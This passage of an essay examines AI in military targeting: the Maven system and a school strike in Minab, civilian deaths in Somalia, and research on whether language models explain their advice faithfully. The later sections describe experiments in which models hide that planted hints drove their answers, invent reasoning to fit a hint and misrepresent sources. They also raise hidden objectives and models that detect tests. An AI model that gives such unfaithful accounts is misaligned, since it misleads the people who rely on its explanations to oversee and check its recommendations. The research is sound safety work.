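These accounts conflict less than they seem to. An outdated record is a human error, and so is trusting software to do a job it wasn't built for. Maven could have worked as designed and still made the attack more likely, by speeding up the work and giving people the false impression that someone or something had checked the records. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, says that in his experience civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which copies existing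 military tasks can speed up such errors. How much difference Maven made at Minab is unknown, because it depends on what staff would have done without it, and the Pentagon hasn't published the evidence.

### The explanation that was missing

Heat maps and feature weights would not have helped. The school's label came from a database, so there was no image for a heat map to mark. If Maven used a learned model to rank the sites, SHAP might have attributed most of the school's high rank to "Revolutionary Guard facility" and some to "next to a naval base". This explanation could have been faithful to the ranking, and it would have made the attack look better justified.

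The staff needed to know the provenance of the entry: who had recorded it, from what source, and when somebody had last confirmed it. They also needed to see it beside everything else that was known about the site. From what Bloomberg reported, the comparison would have looked something like this:

| Source | Date | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| US databases | Years old; exact date unpublished | A Revolutionary Guard facility |
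| Commercial satellite images | By 2017 | Walls and entrances separating the site from the base |
| Commercial satellite image | 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch, playground markings |
| Analyst's note in another system | 2019 | The site had changed |
| School website and Google Maps | Undated | A school |

Reading this table requires no knowledge of neural networks. An officer who saw it would probably have asked for a new picture of the site.

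Even the date alone would have been informative. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 per cent of the buildings on a list change their use every year. The chance that a record is still right after *t* years is then 0.99ᵗ, so about 10 of every 1,000 records will be wrong after one year and about 96 after ten. Few of those 96 buildings will have become schools, but a commander who sees "last confirmed ten years ago" on most of his list knows that dozens of the places he is about to attack aren't what the list says they are.

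Showing conflicts between databases takes more work. Software can match records by coordinates and alert the user when a later record disagrees with an earlier one, but only if the databases are connected, and in this case they were not. It will also raise false alarms, for instance when two analysts describe the same barracks in different words, and staff who have dismissed many false alarms may also dismiss a real conflict.

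The easiest improvement would have been to state plainly what Maven does not check. Palantir has said in its defence that identifying deficiencies in the intelligence isn't its job, and users needed to be told that before the war. It would be better to show the gaps on each target, with a line such as "Last confirmed: unknown" or "Not compared with public maps", because users would soon stop noticing a general disclaimer on the login page. The target should then stay off the list until a named person has dealt with the gap.

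Since the strike, Palantir has added features that review the intelligence behind a target again, look for reasons to disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that they had already caught some anomalies. This is clearly an improvement, but it could also strengthen the belief that led people astray in February. Suppose a list contains 20 outdated records, and staff who check by hand find half of them, so 10 remain. The results with the new software depend on how good it is and on whether the staff keep checking:

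| Who checks | Software finds 40% | Software finds 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 12 remain | 4 remain |
| Software and staff | 6 remain | 2 remain |

(The second row assumes that people and software miss records independently.) If the software finds only 40 per cent of the outdated records and the staff stop looking, more of them stay on the list than before the features existed. Users therefore have to know the software's catch rate, and someone has to measure it by planting outdated records on practice lists.

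The best objection is that commanders had been warned and went ahead anyway, so they might have ignored the table too. The Lavender case gives reason to take this seriously. But the warnings that CNN describes seem to have concerned the intelligence in general, and a message about an old database is easier to dismiss than a picture of a playground attached to the next day's target. More people would also have seen the picture, and any of them could have objected.

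### The duty to check

Hitting the wrong building isn't automatically a crime, since the law allows for reasonable mistakes. But in September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission wrote that the Americans had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond mere negligence" because they knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity.

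A check seems to have been feasible. If an analyst needed ten minutes to compare each target with a recent satellite image and a public map, 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or a little over eight hours for 20 analysts. An analyst could quickly spot a football pitch and a playground, though ten minutes might not be enough to find a bunker under a factory. The compound had also been in the database for years, so staff could have checked it long before anyone planned an attack.

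The military could reply that speed and surprise matter most in the opening strikes of a war, but that is a poor excuse for a cursory check of a fixed building, which would still have been there the next day. It would excuse such a check of a missile launcher that might drive away. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* relays reports that staff had added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the weeks beforehand. This pace also achieved less than its supporters hoped. By July, according to O'Connor, the head of Central Command was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, while the war continued.

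Recklessness is harder to establish than a failure to check because it depends on what particular people knew. An officer who had been told that the whole list was out of date knew that some entries must be wrong, even if he couldn't say which. But one who never received the warnings and honestly believed that Maven looked for old records may have been careless without being reckless.

### Approval and control

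Two days before Bloomberg's investigation came out, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US Congress held a hearing on military AI and human rights, reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that when AI compresses the process, it becomes difficult to tell whether anybody really exercised judgement before a strike.

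The Minab strike fits this description well. Somebody must have approved the school as a target, and the approval added nothing if that person saw only the database label and Maven's recommendation. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators' time to review targets is "exceedingly small".

An armed force could, however, measure how much control its staff have. In an exercise, it could hide 20 schools and clinics among 1,000 military sites, give the staff the software and time they would have in a war, and count how many of the 20 they reject. If they reject none, their approval gives them no control. If they reject most of the schools when given a day but none when given an hour, commanders would know that they cannot responsibly approve targets at the faster pace.

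Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted policymakers to worry less about how autonomous a system is and more about whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. He added that it can be difficult to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation.

His point about auditing applies to only part of the Minab case. Investigators could trace the wrong label through ordinary records, and apparently did. To find out why Maven recommended the site for the first day, they would need the software version that ran, the data it had at the time, and whatever the staff typed into it, including anything they asked the language model that the military has connected to Maven. If nobody saved these, investigators could explain why the school was on the list but not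 why it was near the top.

Audits are also more useful before an attack. A team that checked 50 random sites from the database in January would have had a good idea of how many records were wrong. If 10 per cent were wrong, the chance of the sample including none of them would have been only about 1 in 200.

### Maven's early years in Somalia

The only published attempt to measure whether Maven changed the harm to civilians over many strikes concerns a much older version. Shabibi's investigation, which Airwars published with The Intercept in November 2026, compares the two years before Maven reached Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, which come from Airwars' records of strikes that local or other sources attributed to US forces:

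| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the greater number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher death toll per strike accounts for about 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but a difference of this size could easily arise by chance, because one in seven of the 64 earlier strikes is only about nine.

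Other changes around the same time could each have raised the number of deaths without any AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. It also let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes.

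The counts depend on which reports one accepts. US forces have confirmed five civilian deaths. An archived Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, puts the total for the whole campaign at 91 to 167, counting only deaths that US forces have confirmed or at least two credible sources reported. The new analysis finds at least 104 in four years alone, so it must use looser criteria or newer data.

The headline of The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate, but readers may infer a cause that the data can't establish. Shabibi himself makes the more careful claim that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is fair, and it puts the burden of proof on those who say it did. But the looser rules could also have hidden a real improvement. Maven's makers wanted more strikes, since one of its aims was to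 find more targets faster. If the software made each strike a little safer but helped the military carry out more than twice as many, it could still have led to more civilian deaths overall.

Comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes under the same rules that didn't could settle much of this, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

### Secrecy and what survivors are owed

Nearly all the information that mattered in the Minab strike seems to have been readable, but explainable AI can't make people share information they have. A family in Minab knows as little about a readable database entry that the Pentagon keeps secret as about a neural network that nobody understands.

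Maven's role in an earlier strike became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. In October 2019 a Syrian farm worker called Barakat was driving home with two friends near the village of Barisha while American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's software picked out a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The software may well have been right that there was a vehicle, but Barakat would want to know why anyone thought it belonged to an enemy.

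Secrecy has been growing. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) notes that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the Minab school had been struck. Trump nevertheless blamed Iran in March, and later said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March what part Maven had played. The Pentagon has not answered publicly, citing its investigation, although officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months.

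Armed forces have good reasons to keep some things secret, but these reasons cover little of what survivors need to know. A full account of how Maven ranks targets would help an enemy hide from it, and an early statement can be wrong or prejudice a trial. The Pentagon could still say that it hit the school, what it thought the building was, how old that information was, whether software recommended the target, and who was responsible for checking it. Iran would learn almost nothing from this beyond what Bloomberg has already published.

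The families have the strongest claim to such an account because the missiles killed their children, and an admission is the least they are owed. People who live beside other old bases also have a claim, because they may be next. If one outdated record led to an attack, they need to know whether anyone has looked for more. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) argues that the law of armed conflict requires taking the strike seriously in order to learn from it and prevent another. Lewis makes a practical argument. He told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the results afterwards, because a military that doesn't check can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

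Hudson wants a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Pausing Maven altogether would be a lot to ask of an army at war, and might push its staff back to slower methods that use the same bad records. A narrower pause would be easier to defend. After Minab, the military could have suspended strikes on every fixed target that nobody had confirmed in the past year, until an analyst had looked at a recent picture of it. It could have started within hours, when some of its own people already knew what they had hit.

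## Language models that give reasons for military advice

Many staff who use Maven can now also question a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to write a plausible continuation of whatever it receives. If it recommends a target, they can ask why, and it will answer in clear prose within seconds. But experiments since 2023 show that the reasons a model writes often leave out what determined its answer.

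### Which models the Pentagon uses

American forces have a portal called GenAI.mil for unclassified work. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to it on 31 August 2026, when it already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A senior official later said that more than 2 million people had used the portal in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

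Intelligence and targeting mostly happen on classified networks. In May the War Department announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on these networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement lists its purposes as combining data, understanding the situation and helping people decide, and doesn't mention human review. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a separate project that uses software agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves.

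Maven used Anthropic's models until 2026. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the company wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the models for "all lawful purposes", declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and moved Maven to other models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better and found Grok much faster. He didn't say whether anyone had compared the quality of the models' explanations.

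OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains the most detailed public promise about human review. Under the contract, the military won't use OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law or policy requires human control, or to take over high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules. The models run only in the cloud, so they can't operate on a munition that has lost its radio link. OpenAI adds that its own cleared staff are "in the loop", meaning engineers and safety researchers who support the system, not people who approve each attack.

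This clause is weaker than it sounds, because it requires a human only where some other rule already does. It also lets the military use a model to recommend a strike, as long as a person approves it. The published wording doesn't require that person to have time to check the model's reasons. Staff may also be under pressure to use the models whether or not people check them. One official told Vincent that staff can't bring him a product unless they have run it through AI at least once.

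### Why a fluent answer looks like an explanation

A prose answer seems to explain more than a heat map because it mentions things people reason with, such as lorries and guards, and the reader can ask a follow-up question. Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people naturally read these as a record of how the model reached its conclusion. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 research papers that involved chains of thought. In 217 of them, the method or the safety argument depended on the chain being a true record. The share was higher in papers on autonomous systems (14 of 37).

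A language model generates its reasons the same way it generates the rest of its text. It calculates each word, or piece of a word, from its standing instructions, any documents the software has fetched, the question, and what it has written so far. A phrase in a fetched document can change the recommendation without appearing in the reasons, because nothing in this process forces the model to list what influenced it.

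Lindsey and colleagues, whose work Barez and colleagues describe, observed this in simple arithmetic. They traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that it combined something like a lookup table for rough sums with more exact calculation. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school. Its answer was correct, but its plausible explanation left out the lookup table.

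A chain of thought is more likely to show how a model reached its answer when the model can't do the task without it. A model planning a convoy's fuel stops probably needs to write down the intermediate sums, and a mistake in one will carry through to the plan. But a model can often judge whether a site looks hostile without writing any steps, so the steps it does write may have no effect on its judgement.

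### What planted hints have shown

Researchers usually test faithfulness by asking a model a question twice, the second time with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. When the model switches to that answer, the hint almost certainly influenced the model, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

Miles Turpin and colleagues made an early version of this test famous in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts containing example questions in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often chose B when it was wrong and wrote detailed reasons for it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent, and according to Barez and colleagues, the models' reasons never mentioned the pattern.

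Those models are long out of date. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length. They added hints of six kinds to the questions, such as an expert's supposed opinion or an answer key hidden in the formatting. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used the same six kinds of hint on 12 models that anyone can download. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the share of these in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. The higher scores may not show progress, because DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this study and 39 per cent in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that he used a broader test for acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed. We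 therefore can't treat any of these figures as the general rate at which models are honest about their reasons.

Models acknowledged a hint about stolen answers 79.4 per cent of the time, but acknowledged a remark that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5 per cent of the time. An existing label on a target is rather like that remark, because both give the model a conclusion that somebody has already reached.

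By a rough count of keywords, about 87.5 per cent of the models' chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. An officer whose software shows only the final answer would miss most of these mentions.

The experiment closest to military software is in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026). Models used for real work often get information through a tool, such as a database search, rather than from the person asking. The researchers gave 15 models clues about a user's preferences, for example that the user was conservative, and then asked a question such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They put the same clue either in the user's message or in a tool's result.

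All 15 models were less likely to record their decision to follow the clue when it came through the tool than when it came in the user's message. They were also less likely to record it when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it. Telling the models to attribute every piece of information to its source didn't reliably help. The gap between messages and tools narrowed in seven models and widened in four, and it narrowed partly because the models acknowledged clues in the user's message less often.

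The result is worrying, even though these 15 models aren't the ones Maven uses and following a user's politics is different from accepting a false label on a building. An old label in a targeting database would reach the model in the way that is least likely to show up in its reasoning.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked whether a model's explanation of one case helps an observer to predict its answer in a similar case. The observers were other models, which made each prediction with and without the explanation. The score was

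(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, it removes 30 per cent of the errors (0.09 ÷ 0.30), so the score is 30 per cent. All 18 models tested scored between 11 and 37 per cent, so their explanations contained real information.

But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled every observer. In one case, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. A commander who trusted the neutral-sounding principle would have been wrong about how the model decides whom to kill.

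These results are consistent, because explanations that are informative on average can still be wrong about the particular strike a commander has to approve. The same is true of the post hoc explanations that Rudin criticises.

### A recommendation with a missing reason

Suppose a planning officer asks a language model whether a walled compound should go on tomorrow's target list. The software adds the compound's file, which begins "hostile logistics site", to her question before passing it to the model. The model recommends a strike and gives three reasons: lorries arrive at night, guards stand at the gate, and radio traffic nearby has doubled in a week. All three are true, but the answer doesn't mention that the file had already labelled the compound hostile.

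The compound is in fact a food warehouse. The lorries come at night because the roads are safer then, and the guards are there to stop looting. The officer could find out that something is wrong in several ways (the times and results are invented):

| Check | Time | What she finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search everything the model received for labels | 1 minute | The file already called the site hostile | Whether the label affected the answer |
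| Remove the label and run the question again, 30 times each way | 5 minutes, mostly the computer's | "Strike" falls from 27 answers in 30 to 8 | Hints of the label elsewhere in the file |
| Open the three cited sources | 20 minutes | The reasons are true, but also fit a warehouse | Sources the model didn't cite |
| Ask for the best case that the site is civilian, without the label | 10 minutes, including checking | A delivery schedule from an aid agency | Evidence that isn't in the file |

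Only the second check shows that the label drove the recommendation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this kind of experiment in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). In one example, the model Gemma misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after two quantities in the code were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The original names caused the mistake, much as the word "hostile" does here. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost one or two dollars, so an armed force could afford one for every target on a list.

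She would have to run the question without the label more than once, because the model still recommends a strike in 8 of 30 attempts. If she tried only once, she would have a 27 per cent chance of seeing "strike" again and concluding that the label made no difference. The chance that three attempts would all recommend a strike is about 2 per cent.

Opening the sources is slower, at 333 hours for 1,000 targets, but it is necessary because a model can misreport what a document contains. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested how models handle source texts that the paper classes as "opposing". In 65.1 per cent of its chains of thought, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then gave an output that wasn't faithful to it. When GPT-4o departed from a source, its reasoning usually didn't mention this. In either case, someone who read only the summary would not know that it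 misrepresented the source.

Asking a language model to argue the opposite case is a good way to find neglected evidence, but the model can write a fluent argument for almost anything. The officer should ignore how persuasive the argument sounds and look for facts she can check, such as the delivery schedule.

The label might have been right, and a model isn't wrong to use a well-founded label. But the officer may count the same evidence twice. Suppose the label led her to think there was a 60 per cent chance that the site was military. She also believes that the model recommends striking 90 per cent of military sites and 10 per cent of civilian ones. If so, a recommendation to strike should multiply the odds by nine, from 1.5 to 13.5, which raises the probability to 93 per cent. But if the model recommends a strike 90 per cent of the time whenever the label is "hostile", whatever the site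 really is, its recommendation adds no evidence and the probability is still 60 per cent.

### What the inside of a model can offer

A model's own account of its reasoning is unreliable, so it would be better to look at the calculation itself. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a trigonometry problem to which they had added a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4. By tracing how the model's internal features influenced one another, the researchers found that it had worked backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. An investigator would want to show the same kind of influence for the word "hostile".

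But this sort of tracing takes a lot of work for a single answer, and Barez and colleagues note that the most detailed methods scale poorly. Faster tools convert a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works, into words or named features. Karvonen and colleagues tested three of these tools by asking an AI agent to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. With each tool, the agent predicted no better than it did from reading the transcript alone.

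The reason was that the tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. One tool's output included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that had an effect. Applied to the compound, such a tool might show that "hostile site" and "recommend strike" were both active in the network, which the officer could have guessed from reading the file.

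Similar tools have done better at finding quirks that researchers deliberately trained into a model, such as a hidden objective, so they could help a weapons reviewer who suspects that someone tampered with a model before delivery. They may also be the only way to investigate questions that changing the prompt can't settle, such as whether a model behaves well in an exercise because it has detected that the exercise is a test. However, nobody can check the tools' answers to such questions.

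For now, a commander can learn almost nothing from a model's internals during an operation. An investigator can learn more, but will usually learn faster by rerunning the original prompt with one thing changed. As in the Minab case, that requires somebody to have saved the model's inputs and the version that ran. The version may be harder to get, because the Pentagon replaced Maven's models within months, and when a company runs its model in its own cloud, an investigator depends on the company to have kept the old version and to let her use it. The contract wording that OpenAI has published doesn't mention keeping old versions or letting investigators use them.

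### Whether a checkable argument is enough

Some people think that if a model's argument is good, it doesn't matter much whether the argument describes how the model reached its advice. We don't ask how a mathematician found a proof, because anyone competent can check each line. Barez and colleagues give a medical version of this view, in which a model reaches the right diagnosis by matching the patient to similar cases but justifies it with textbook knowledge. The justification would still help a doctor verify the diagnosis. Similarly, an officer who can see the rocket launcher in a cited photograph doesn't need to know how the model identified it.

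This view is right about the launcher, but most targeting arguments, unlike correct proofs, can be overturned by evidence they leave out. The argument for striking the compound consisted of three true statements, but the delivery schedule would have refuted it. To trust such an argument, the officer has to know that nobody chose the evidence to fit a conclusion, and a model that starts from the word "hostile" may do that.

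Others think that unfaithful reasons are worse than none. Such reasons give the officer the false confidence that Wood warns of. They also mislead her about the next target, since she will expect the model to be reliable wherever lorries and guards are good evidence. After a mistake, they mislead the engineers looking for the cause. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist, classifies him as a road sign and reports "no obstacles ahead", so that its makers look for the fault in the wrong place.

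Which view is right about approving a single strike depends largely on how often people really check. Suppose officers catch 30 per cent of wrong recommendations when the model gives no reasons. When it gives reasons, they catch 70 per cent if they open the sources and only 20 per cent if they don't, because the reasons reassure them. If they open the sources for a share *q* of the recommendations, they catch

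0.7*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.2 + 0.5*q*

of the errors. That is more than 30 per cent only if *q* is above a fifth. The numbers are invented, but at the 20 seconds a target reported for Lavender, *q* would be zero and the reasons would do harm.

A good argument from a model isn't enough to predict what the model will do or to find out why it failed, however carefully people check the argument. A reviewer deciding where the military may use a model needs to know what affects its recommendations, and should learn this by varying the prompt and seeing how the recommendations change, rather than from the model's own explanation.

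Software could avoid part of the problem by hiding the existing label from the model and asking it to assess the site from the evidence alone. The officer would then compare its answer with the database. A match would be closer to a second opinion, and she could start her review with any site where the two differed. The label could still affect the answer indirectly, since the analysts who wrote the reports in the file may have believed it too. But this check requires only one extra run, and it works whether or not the model can accurately explain how it reached its answer.
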